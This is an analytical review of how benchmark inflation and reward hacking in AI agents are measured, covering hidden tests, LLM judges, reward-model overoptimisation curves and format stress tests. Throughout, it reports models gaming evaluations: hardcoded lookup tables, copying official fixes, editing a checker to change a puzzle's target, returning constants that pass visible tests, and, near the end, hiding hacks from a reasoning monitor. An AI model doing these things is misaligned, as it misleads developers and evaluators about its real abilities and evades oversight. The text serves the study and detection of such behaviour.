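Recall shows that a model has seen a task, but not how many points it gained from seeing it. OpenAI reports evidence that exposure makes success more likely but doesn't estimate the total inflation. A parallel set of tasks built the same way could provide that estimate. OpenAI instead recommended SWE-bench Pro, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete fix. SWE-bench Pro has its own level of difficulty, so the drop in score between the two benchmarks doesn't measure inflation. Epoch AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the older benchmark "Flawed".

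### Whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful

OpenAI has also called for more privately written benchmarks. The main evidence on whether such benchmarks last longer comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who analysed the 60 benchmarks of which 29 were highly saturated. They measure saturation with

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The result is close to 1 when that difference is small relative to SE, and close to 0 when it is large.

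One study compared 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones, found no meaningful difference in saturation, and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent it. But four private benchmarks are too few to support that conclusion. If two of the four were saturated, which is roughly the overall rate, a 95% interval for the true rate among private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. The data are therefore compatible with secrecy greatly reducing saturation or increasing it.

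Akhtar and colleagues made the debatable choice to calculate the standard error in their saturation measure with the square root of the number of questions, instead of the number itself, to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating. A 500-question test whose top five models score between 76% and 80% has a saturation of 0.90, on the border of their highest category. With the ordinary standard error, its saturation would be 0.10, which counts as low. They found that the order of the benchmarks stayed similar under the two methods, but only 18% of the benchmarks remained in the same category. Comparisons between groups are therefore more reliable than the count of 29.

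Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend alone was not statistically significant. The effect of size comes partly from the formula itself, since more questions mean a smaller standard error.

Saturation also differs from inflation, since a private test can saturate because models have mastered its subject, which Akhtar and colleagues regard as real progress. Their result is a reason not to expect a secret test to keep separating the best models for years, but it is little evidence about whether secrecy prevents inflated scores. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the questions, but they can still practise the question type once it is widely known. The parallel form in the 1991 school study also failed to detect this kind of practice.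 Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, regular replacement of questions and rules for when to retire a benchmark.

### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that this kind of practice explains much of what looks like progress or cheating. By "training on the test task" they mean any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, such as adding question-and-answer data or choosing training data that gives the best benchmark scores. It does not involve the test questions themselves, and they consider it acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

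They tested 56 models that had not been through the usual later training as assistants. About half of the argument rests on a regression for accuracy A:

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores begin to rise above the guessing rate r, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage for the same computing power. The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks and estimated θ again.

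| Benchmark and format | Newer models' advantage | After equal preparation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge), multiple choice | 7 points | None detectable |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 19 points | None detectable |
| ARC (school questions), options not listed | None detectable | Not needed |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12 points | None detectable |
| HellaSwag (common sense), options not listed | None detectable | Not needed |
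| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11 points | None detectable |

When the evaluator doesn't list the options, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no advantage on ARC or HellaSwag in this format, but they had a large one when the researchers turned the same questions into multiple choice. Their advantage on MMLU disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options. Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats, so the newer models seem mainly to have become better at multiple-choice questions. The researchers also trained only the older models on similar tasks, which reproduced the advantage of newer models. Equal training for both groups then removed it.

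Practice with one format is a strong rival explanation when the two measures differ in format, because it changes the method effect without any memorised answers or exploit. It is a weaker explanation for the gaps between GSM8K and GSM1k, which have the same format, so the same preparation should help on both. It could still contribute if developers copied features of GSM8K that GSM1k lacks.

Preparing every model equally has drawbacks, however. For mathematics, the researchers trained the models on about 600,000 examples, which may have taught the weaker models skills that the stronger ones already had. The adjusted score measures performance after intensive practice, so the unadjusted score is more relevant to someone who plans to use a model as it is. The method also requires training the model, which is often impossible with commercial models.

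### When a ranking is enough

Moritz Hardt, one of the three researchers, argues more broadly that the main scientific product of benchmarks is the ranking of models, because rankings often carry over to new data and accuracy figures do not. He makes this argument in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay about his book on the subject. Recht and colleagues' results fit this pattern. So do the results from ImageNot, a later test built from noisy web images and designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible. When researchers trained the main ImageNet model designs on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

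Published scores for the same current AI agent can also differ widely. Marie (2026) compares the results that companies published for AutomationBench in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*. Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Meta's scores are about twice as high, but the order is the same. Marie attributes such discrepancies to differences in the benchmark version, the software that runs the agent, the time allowed or the scoring. A comparison between two tests therefore needs the same setup for both, because using a score copied from a company's table could create a gap of more than 20 points by itself.

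Hardt thinks rankings are less reliable for language models than for ImageNet models. The ImageNet models all trained on the same data, but each language model has its own mixture, so a worse model may rank higher because it is better prepared for the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the Qwen 1.5 models clearly outperformed the Llama 2 and Pythia models on MMLU and GSM8K, but that after the same preparation all three families performed about equally for the computing power used to train them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar result for GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark. The two benchmarks ranked models quite differently until every model had received the same kind of preparation, in this case without a separate set of training examples.

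A ranking is enough for choosing between models or training methods, provided the candidates are equally well prepared and their scores are not too close. Even on ImageNet, the order of models with similar scores was unstable. The model that ranked first on the original test came third on the new one, although its accuracy there matched the top model's to one decimal place.

The level of the scores matters when a decision depends on a threshold, such as whether a system makes few enough errors to work unsupervised, or when someone wants to know how much a model has improved. It also matters for detecting reward hacking, because an exploit that raises every model's score equally leaves the ranking unchanged. An evaluator could detect such an exploit only if scores fell on fresh questions that were known to be no harder than the original ones.

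## Hidden tests for the same task

A rebuilt benchmark can show that a model's score is inflated, but usually not which answers inflated it, because its questions differ from the original's. Hidden tests avoid this problem by checking the same work twice. An agent writes one program, and the evaluator runs it on both the tests the agent could see and the hidden ones. Each program then has its own gap between the two scores, and if the gap is large, the evaluator can read the program to find out why.

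### Thirty programming tasks

SpecBench, the benchmark on which Zhao and colleagues found the lookup-table compiler, has 30 tasks of this kind. In each, an agent receives a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, and has to build a complete piece of software. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel. Each visible test checks a single feature, while the hidden tests combine several, for instance by joining tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups in one database query.

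The researchers ran about 2,000 experiments with Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source agent that works with models from many companies. Nearly all the models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, so differences in the gap between visible and hidden scores come almost entirely from the hidden tests.

The worst gaps were on the longest programs. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, the 90th-percentile gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 points, or about 50 points from the smallest task to the largest. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. But length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Only eight tasks are over 25,000 lines, and they differ from the shorter ones in much more than length.

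The experiments also varied the search procedure, which determines the version of its program the agent works on next. Linear keeps revising a single version and submits the last one. Autoresearch does the same but keeps whichever version has the highest visible score. AIDE, which produced the lookup table, explores several branches and expands the most promising. None was consistently best. Codex had its highest hidden score with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points with all three. Since Linear doesn't choose among versions by score, selection for lucky or overfitted versions can't be the main reason for Claude Code's gap.

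### Whether every gap is hacking

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as evidence that the agent gamed the visible tests, since the hidden tests require nothing beyond the specification. A gap does show that a program fails to meet the specification, but the cause may be an ordinary bug rather than an exploit.

Even without reward hacking, a program can score lower on tests that combine features than on tests of single features. Suppose each feature works with probability p in any given test, independently of the others. A program then passes a test of one feature with probability p and a test that combines k features with probability pᵏ, so the expected gap is p − pᵏ.

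| Reliability of each feature | Visible score | Hidden score, four features per test | Hidden score, eight features per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 66% |

With four features per test, the less reliable program has a gap of 14 points and the other has a gap of 3, although their visible scores are only 4 points apart. With eight features, the less reliable program's gap is 29 points. Ordinary bugs could therefore produce both of SpecBench's main trends, larger gaps for weaker models and larger gaps on longer programs, if the tests for longer programs need more parts to work together. Such bugs could not plausibly explain a gap of 97 points.

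The researchers inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare, which supports this reading. Most of the failures they classified involved features that did not work together or unusual cases that the agent had overlooked. Weaker models failed to combine features more often.

Zhao and colleagues also expanded the visible set with tests that combine features. If the gaps arose mainly because agents ignored whatever the visible tests left out, these additions should have reduced them. On the database task the gap fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. On several other tasks the gap barely changed, which suggests that the combinations were hard to program. On the C compiler the gap grew by 25 points, which the researchers attribute to conflicting requirements in the larger set of tests. But difficulty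 alone should lower the visible score as well, so the gap may instead have grown because the agents fitted their programs more closely to the visible tests.

A different C compiler is an even clearer counterexample. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it under human supervision, using a public collection of more than 900 C programs as its tests, and nobody optimised it for SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all the failures were on 61 hidden tests that check whether a compiler rejects invalid programs, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The public collection contains only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues call this reward hacking too, but it fits Koretz and Béguin's description of an implicit element, something that matters to the conclusion but is missing from the test.

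The size of that gap also depends on which hidden tests the researchers chose. Of the 299 hidden tests, 150 came from the same public collection that guided the compiler's development, so they were not really hidden. The compiler passes that whole collection, so it passed about 99 of the other 149 tests, or 66%. On those tests alone, the gap would have been about 31 points.

An earlier version of the study used an even broader definition. It examined programs that speed up a single operation on a graphics processor, and counted an optimisation as hacking if the operation ran faster alone but training a whole AI model did not become faster. By that definition, 73.8% of the optimisations were hacks. But if an operation takes 2% of the training time, making it instantaneous would speed up training by only about 2%, and a smaller gain could easily be lost in measurement noise.

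In some settings, a gap does prove hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle, such as combining 6, 83, 96 and 10 to make 57. The model writes its answer in one file and can edit the file that checks it. One model could not reach 57, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach. The training metric is whether the checking file accepts the answer, and the sibling measure is whether the answer solves the original puzzle. A model can pass the first and fail the second only if it has tampered with a file.

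When Khalifa and colleagues moved to ordinary programming problems with up to three visible tests each, they stopped treating a failed hidden test as proof of reward hacking. One task was to find the largest number below n that divides n. The visible tests used 3 and 7, for which the answer is 1, and a model submitted a program that always returned 1. In another case, a model wrote a sensible general method that mishandled overlapping time intervals, which none of the visible tests contained. Both programs pass the visible tests but give wrong answers on other inputs, and an evaluator has to read them to see that only the first is a hack.

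### How often the hidden tests were right

Gabor and colleagues checked the verdicts of hidden tests against human judgement. Their benchmark, EvilGenie, contains 154 difficult programming contest problems. An agent has ten minutes and a folder with the problem, the visible tests and the script that runs them, all of which it can edit. The researchers used hidden tests, language model judges and a check for edited test files to detect hacking. A person then reviewed the submissions that any of these methods flagged.

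Nine of the problems were ambiguous, for instance because the tests accepted only one of several correct answers. Agents hacked these much more often, and some were almost impossible to pass without hacking. The table shows Claude Code's results on the other 145 problems, with the published percentages converted to counts.

| Human verdict | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
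|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Stored answers | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Heuristic (no general solution) | 3 | 3 | 24 |

Seventy programs passed the visible tests, and the hidden tests flagged six of them. Four of the six were hacks or heuristics, so precision was 67%. Three other heuristics also passed the hidden tests, so the hidden tests caught four of the seven hacks and heuristics, a sensitivity of 57%. They wrongly flagged 2 of the 63 honest programs.

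The sample is far too small for these figures to be reliable. The 95% interval runs from about 22% to 96% for precision and from 18% to 90% for sensitivity. If the reviewer had changed the verdict on one flagged program, precision would have moved by 17 points. Across all three agents and all 154 problems, the hidden tests flagged 14 programs, 10 of them correctly (a precision of 71%), and missed seven other hacks (a sensitivity of 59%). The intervals are somewhat narrower but still run from 42% to 92% for precision and from 33% to 82% for sensitivity. Any hacks that nobody detected would lower the sensitivity further.

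The definition of hacking has an even larger effect. If heuristics don't count, only one of the six flags on Claude Code's programs was correct, and the hidden tests missed no hacks among the programs that passed the visible tests. If every hack and heuristic counts, including the 26 that failed a visible test, sensitivity falls to 4 out of 33, or 12%. Khalifa and colleagues exclude programs that failed a visible test because they earned no reward, while Gabor and colleagues include them to measure how often models try to cheat. Excluding them makes more sense for detecting inflated scores, as long as a program must pass every visible test to get credit. SpecBench instead scores programs by the share of tests passed, so even a failed attempt to store answers can add points.

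### Hidden tests and language model judges

Gabor and colleagues concluded that a language model judge detected hacking well and that hidden tests added little. On the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, the GPT-5 judge missed 2 of 12 hacks and wrongly flagged 3 other submissions. The hidden tests flagged only 6 hacks, along with 3 heuristic solutions and 3 honest programs.

The comparison favours the judges, however. The human reviewer saw only submissions that some method had flagged, so a hack that no method flagged counts as honest. The reviewer saw the three heuristics that passed all of the hidden tests because GPT-5 had flagged them. With hidden tests alone, nobody would have known about these misses.

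Contest programs are also short and easy to read. Gabor and colleagues cite figures from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, for GPT-5 as a judge on more complex tasks. It missed 16.7% of hacks, the same rate as on EvilGenie, but wrongly flagged 4.6% of honest runs, compared with 1% on EvilGenie. The EvilGenie judge also received only the problem and the final program, which may not reveal a hack. In one *BAITBENCH* task, all 41 runs that two judges agreed were hacks could be identified only from the record of the agent's actions.

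Later studies have mostly tested judges rather than hidden tests against labelled examples. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) tested four models as judges on 1,577 coding samples. Shao and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 53 answers to scientific research questions, where the hack was to copy the solution from a published paper. The table lists these results alongside those from EvilGenie.

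| Detector | Examples | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests (Gabor and colleagues) | 70 programs that passed the visible tests | 67% | 57% |
| GPT-5 as judge (Gabor and colleagues) | 308 submissions | about 77% | 83% |
| Four judges (*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*) | 1,577 coding samples | 81% to 92% | 67% to 87% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge (Shao and colleagues) | 53 scientific answers | 94% | 76% |

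The rows are not directly comparable, because precision depends on how common hacks are. The published accuracy and error rates imply that about 37% of the 1,577 coding samples were hacks. Kimi K2.5, the most accurate of the four judges, caught 87% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the honest samples, so its precision was 91%. With the same error rates, its precision would be much lower if hacks were rare.

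Judges can also do much worse. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) tested judges on 517 generated records of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. Three software engineers had checked the records. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the hacks. Real hacks may be even harder to detect, because the engineers tended to reject generated examples of subtler kinds of hack.

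Some hacks can be found only by examining what the agent did. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used judges to audit 3,810 passing runs from five agent benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Pro, which scores agents on hidden tests they are not supposed to see. The audit still found a hack in 73% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks that Anthropic's Fable 5 passed. The most common method was to find the official fix in the project's history. More hidden tests of the same behaviour would not expose a copied fix, because it is correct code.

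Luo and colleagues counted a run as a hack only if the record showed a specific exploit, a deliberate choice to use it, and an effect on the score. One judge read each run, a second tried to overturn the verdict, and another model settled disagreements. To check this procedure, two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs as honest, hacked, or undeserving of a pass for some other reason. They agreed on 31, and the judges gave the same verdict on all 31. This is encouraging, but it excludes the eight runs the researchers disagreed on, which were presumably the hardest. Even for clear cases, 31 matches out of 31 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 11%.

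### Scoring the task without the shortcut

A hidden test suite measures how far a program's visible score overstates what the program can do. Shao and colleagues instead compare scores on the same task with and without a shortcut to measure how many points the shortcut adds.

The researchers' method for finding shortcuts, HackDetect, searches the records of finished runs for suspicious events. A language model then judges which of these affected the score, and automated checks confirm that the evidence it cites exists. They audited 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks and reported problems in 431, or 18%.

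That percentage is not an estimate of how common hacking is. FrontierScience, a set of scientific research questions, accounts for 331 of the 431 cases, and the audit included only runs that had passed. On five other benchmarks, the researchers audited runs they had already picked out as suspicious. On AutoLab, a set of research and engineering tasks, they counted 24 of 36 tasks because a shortcut was available, but the agents solved several of these honestly. In one, the agent could have read the stored results expected from a database operation, but it wrote a genuine program.

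The researchers could calculate the score inflation in only five cases. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Shortcut | Inflation | Where the comparison came from |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer gave full marks to an empty summary | 1.00 | Rescoring after a check for a valid submission |
| A loophole in the scoring on EdgeBench | 0.859 | Scores published by EdgeBench's developers |
| Feedback on EdgeBench that revealed hidden targets | 0.835 | Scores published by EdgeBench's developers |
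| Variables listed with causes before effects | 0.621 | A test case the researchers built themselves |
| Copying from the source paper on FrontierScience | 0.447 | Runs that did not rely on the paper |

The range of 0.45 to 1.00 shows that a shortcut can account for most or all of a score. It is a poor guide to the typical effect, because a shortcut that added only two points would have been much less likely to reach the table. For each case, someone had to notice the shortcut, confirm that it earned credit and have a comparable score without it. EdgeBench included its two examples to illustrate serious failures, and Shao and colleagues built the causal discovery case to show how a legitimate-looking program could exploit a benchmark.

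The FrontierScience figure may also reflect factors other than the shortcut. Answers that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403, a difference of 0.447. If the runs that found the paper also searched more persistently or had easier questions, part of that difference would have remained without the paper.

Rerunning a whole benchmark avoids much of this selection, because the result includes the tasks on which the shortcut made no difference. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reran a version of SWE-bench with access to known fixes blocked. The score of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting fell from 91.2% to 82.0%. This 9-point drop is large for a leaderboard but far smaller than the drop in any of the five cases above. It could still overstate the shortcut's effect, since Luo and colleagues note that Cursor also restricted internet access, which may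 have deprived the agent of legitimate help such as documentation.

A model may also cheat on tasks it could have solved honestly. Luo and colleagues found hacks on 71 of the 104 SWE-bench Pro tasks GPT-5.6 Sol passed. GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, hacked none of the tasks it passed, yet passed only eight fewer. Among Anthropic's models, by contrast, Fable 5.1 hacked far less than Fable 5 but passed 13 fewer tasks, 12 of which Fable 5 had passed by hacking. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the newer models may be more capable and the test conditions differed. But they show why the share of hacked passes can be a poor guide to how much hacking inflates the score.

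The measured effect of a hack depends on which scores are compared. SpecBench's lookup-table compiler had a 97-point gap between visible and hidden tests, which is the right figure for someone deciding whether to use the program. The agent's honest compiler had already passed 53% of the visible tests, so by Shao and colleagues' method the shortcut added only 44 points. That figure is more useful for correcting the agent's benchmark score, but an evaluator can calculate it only after finding the shortcut. Neither figure shows how often a gap of a given size turns out to be a hack. Estimating that requires human review of many programs, as in EvilGenie, and preferably far more than the six that the hidden tests flagged for Claude Code.

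## Comparing the reward with a held-out score during training

Hidden tests are usually used to compare two scores for a finished program. Developers can similarly compare a model's reward with its held-out score at every checkpoint during training and plot both as curves. Both scores usually rise at first, because getting better at the task is often the easiest way to earn more reward. If the reward keeps rising after the held-out score levels off or starts to fall, that is a warning sign of reward hacking.

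A single comparison at the end of training can miss earlier changes. Suppose the held-out score rises from 50% to 60% and then falls back to 50%, while the reward rises throughout. The final figures show that the two measures diverged, but not that an earlier checkpoint scored 10 points higher on the held-out measure. Hacking can also start and stop during training. *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* describes a small experiment, with one random seed, that trained a language model to play the word game Wordle. The flawed reward gave points for coloured tiles, and in some runs longer games earned more. In one run the model began to exploit the tile points during training but had stopped by the final checkpoint.

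### Reward models and a gold standard

Developers often train language models against a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. Asking people to rate answers at every checkpoint would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the 2022 study behind the earlier formula for noisy selection, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

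They plotted this score against the model's distance from its starting point, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D_KL = E[log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

Here π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the optimised and original models give to an answer y, and the average is over answers from the optimised model. With d = √D_KL, the gold score R followed one of two formulas:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

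Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. Roughly, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The table shows the curve for the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4.

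| KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 9 | 1.68 |
| 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 36 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 0.00 |

The gold score stays within about 7% of its maximum between 9 and 36, so with ordinary measurement noise an evaluator could easily miss the peak. If the proxy score keeps rising over that range, the growing gap between the two scores gives an earlier warning than the fall in the gold score.

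Larger language models gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at a similar distance from the starting model, and the final gap between proxy and gold scores was similar. A KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point, raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold score.

The gold model supplied the proxy's training labels and also scored the result, so the experiment could show where the proxy differed from the gold model but not where the gold model differed from human judgment. If both models overvalued long answers, longer answers would have counted as real progress. A single fixed scorer also can't represent disagreement among the people it replaces.

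Later work found the same curve without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Its gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human ones, so it also used a model in place of human judges. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

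*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that earlier research often did not ask how far a proxy's preference data could support optimisation. An optimisation distance that is safe for a proxy trained on a lot of data may be too far for one trained on little, so a limit found in one project may not suit another.

### Known biases in a judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which exploits a reward contains. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by adding one themselves. Their environment, CHERRL, has two language model judges. One scores an answer against a written list of criteria, and the other checks only for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. The training reward is

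reward = clean score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 otherwise. The clean score is the sibling measure, and the average gap is exactly half the share of answers with the feature. Noise and method effects cancel because the same clean score appears on both sides, which would not happen with two separate tests. But the clean judge is still a language model, so any biases of its own remain in both scores.

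They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. They used four biases for each kind, which made eight runs. In six of them, the training reward kept climbing while the clean score levelled off or fell. The table gives the step at which hacking began.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Range across thresholds | Odds ratio |
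|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Polite or reassuring closings | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Particular closing phrases | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part structure | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The researchers defined the onset as the first step at which the gap reached a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12 and the feature appeared in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the answers with the highest rewards. They averaged both measures over five steps to reduce noise and found the onset for each of the 12 combinations of thresholds. They used the most common result as the official onset and the earliest and latest as the range. Checking for the feature is more useful outside CHERRL, where a gap may grow for reasons unrelated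 to the suspected exploit.

The odds ratio helps explain why some exploits appeared much later than others. It compares the odds that a good answer has a feature with the odds that a poor answer does, using only the first 60 steps. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so early training, which favoured good answers, did little to reinforce it. Features with ratios near 1 appeared much sooner. The rank correlation across the six runs is strong, at about −0.8, but six runs is a small sample.

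The three-part structure had no sharp onset. Its share among the highest-scoring answers took about 140 steps to grow from 20% to 30% at each of three bonus sizes. Even when the researchers asked the untrained model directly, it produced this structure only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A single onset step is therefore somewhat arbitrary for exploits that a model learns slowly.

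Two runs produced no hacking, one with a bonus for polite closings on the instruction tasks and one with a bonus for the three-part structure on the health tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the model's ordinary answers for it to discover the bonus before training ended, and that longer training might have changed this. In the two self-praise runs, hacking appeared only after step 400, so a gap that stays small for hundreds of steps does not show that a reward is safe.

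The researchers also tested whether language models could find the onset of hacking without the clean score. Their detection agent, which compares early and late answers and runs its own calculations, missed the official onset by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the slow three-part structure. A simpler monitor, which read samples from each of 16 steps separately, missed the hacking in three of the six runs, and still missed three when it could see the training reward. All six runs contained hacking, so the tests couldn't measure how often either method would raise a false alarm.

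### Damage that a distant test can miss

Wang and colleagues then tested the finished models on a benchmark from the trained domain and on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares pairs of answers.

| Training | Score in the trained domain | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions: before training | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Instructions: clean reward | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Instructions: particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
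| Instructions: three-part structure | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Instructions: self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| Health: before training | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| Health: clean reward | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Health: particular closing phrases | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Health: polite or reassuring closings | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| Health: self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |

The model that learned self-praise on the instruction tasks scored almost 10 points lower in that domain than the model trained on the clean reward, yet it scored 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. An evaluator with only Arena-Hard as a sibling measure would have missed the damage. The researchers suspect that the learned habits raise the scores given by Arena-Hard's judge. Arena-Hard scores also started so low that they had little room to fall. WritingBench, another general test, did reveal the damage. All three hacked instruction models scored 3.9 or 4.0 on it, compared with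 4.4 after clean training.

The health results show another way to miss the damage. Two hacked models scored slightly higher in their domain than the original model, so comparing scores before and after training would suggest modest progress, even though the clean reward produced a larger improvement on the same training tasks. Most developers have no clean reward to compare against, but they can at least check whether the held-out score rose as much as it usually does with similar training.

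### Changing the format of an answer

An evaluator can also look for hacking by giving the same judge an altered answer. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) change an answer's format but keep its meaning, such as by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. They keep the length within 5% of the original so that it doesn't affect the result. If the score falls sharply, part of the original score probably came from presentation. The score for the reformatted answer serves as the second measure.

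In one example, a repetitive answer full of bullet points and headings received 8.2 out of 10 from the judge but only 5.1 from people. A clear summary received 8.1 from the judge and 7.9 from people. The judge's scores alone could not distinguish the two answers, but changing the format lowered the judge's score for the repetitive answer by 0.31 and for the summary by only 0.08.

The full test compares this drop with the drop from a change to the content:

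G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content)

A value above 0.6 counts as a sign of hacking. For the clear summary, Δ_content was 0.15 and G was about 0.35. For the repetitive answer, Δ_content was −0.12, because the change raised its score, and G comes to 1.6. The paper describes G as lying between 0 and 1, so the calculation presumably needs a rule for negative values. Despite their name, the content changes paraphrase or condense an answer and must preserve its meaning, so they test sensitivity to wording more than to quality.

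The complete system adds a detector that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and another that looks for right answers with invalid reasoning. On 1,200 human-labelled answers, the paper reports 74.2% precision and 78.6% sensitivity. It reports the same figures for summaries judged by GPT-4, the best of eight combinations of task and judge. Across all eight, precision averages about 72% and sensitivity about 76%. In a separate study of 2,156 episodes from games and simulations, where the researchers varied features such as the physics, precision was 78.4% and sensitivity 81.7%.

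Sensitivity depends heavily on the kind of exploit, as the next table shows for language models.

| Exploit | Format test alone | Correlation tracker alone | All detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76% | 48% | 79% |
| Confident false statements | 14% | 70% | 72% |
| Agreement with whatever the user believes | 12% | 67% | 71% |
| Invented citations | 18% | 71% | 75% |

An invented citation earns the same credit in a paragraph as in a bullet point, so changing the format barely changes the score. The correlation tracker detects most of these cases because people rate the answers lower than the judge does.

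Akter and colleagues also used the tracker to find when reward hacking began. When GPT-4 was the judge during training, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first of ten checkpoints to 0.61 at the last, and the tracker raised a warning at the fourth. Across their experiments, warnings came a median of three checkpoints before people preferred the trained model's answers less than half the time. However, the correlation would not change if an exploit raised every answer's score by the same amount.

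### A penalty on written reasoning

The measure that training improves can also be a count of bad behaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), by Google's Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

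Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results of a small run that was not part of any production model. Hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A monitor that searched only the reasoning would have shown a large improvement while signs of hacking in the solutions increased.

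If the signs of hacking in the solutions are proportional to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while hacks it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Open discussion therefore seems to have declined less than the 61% fall in hacking terms suggests, perhaps because the model still mentioned many hacks but said less about each one.

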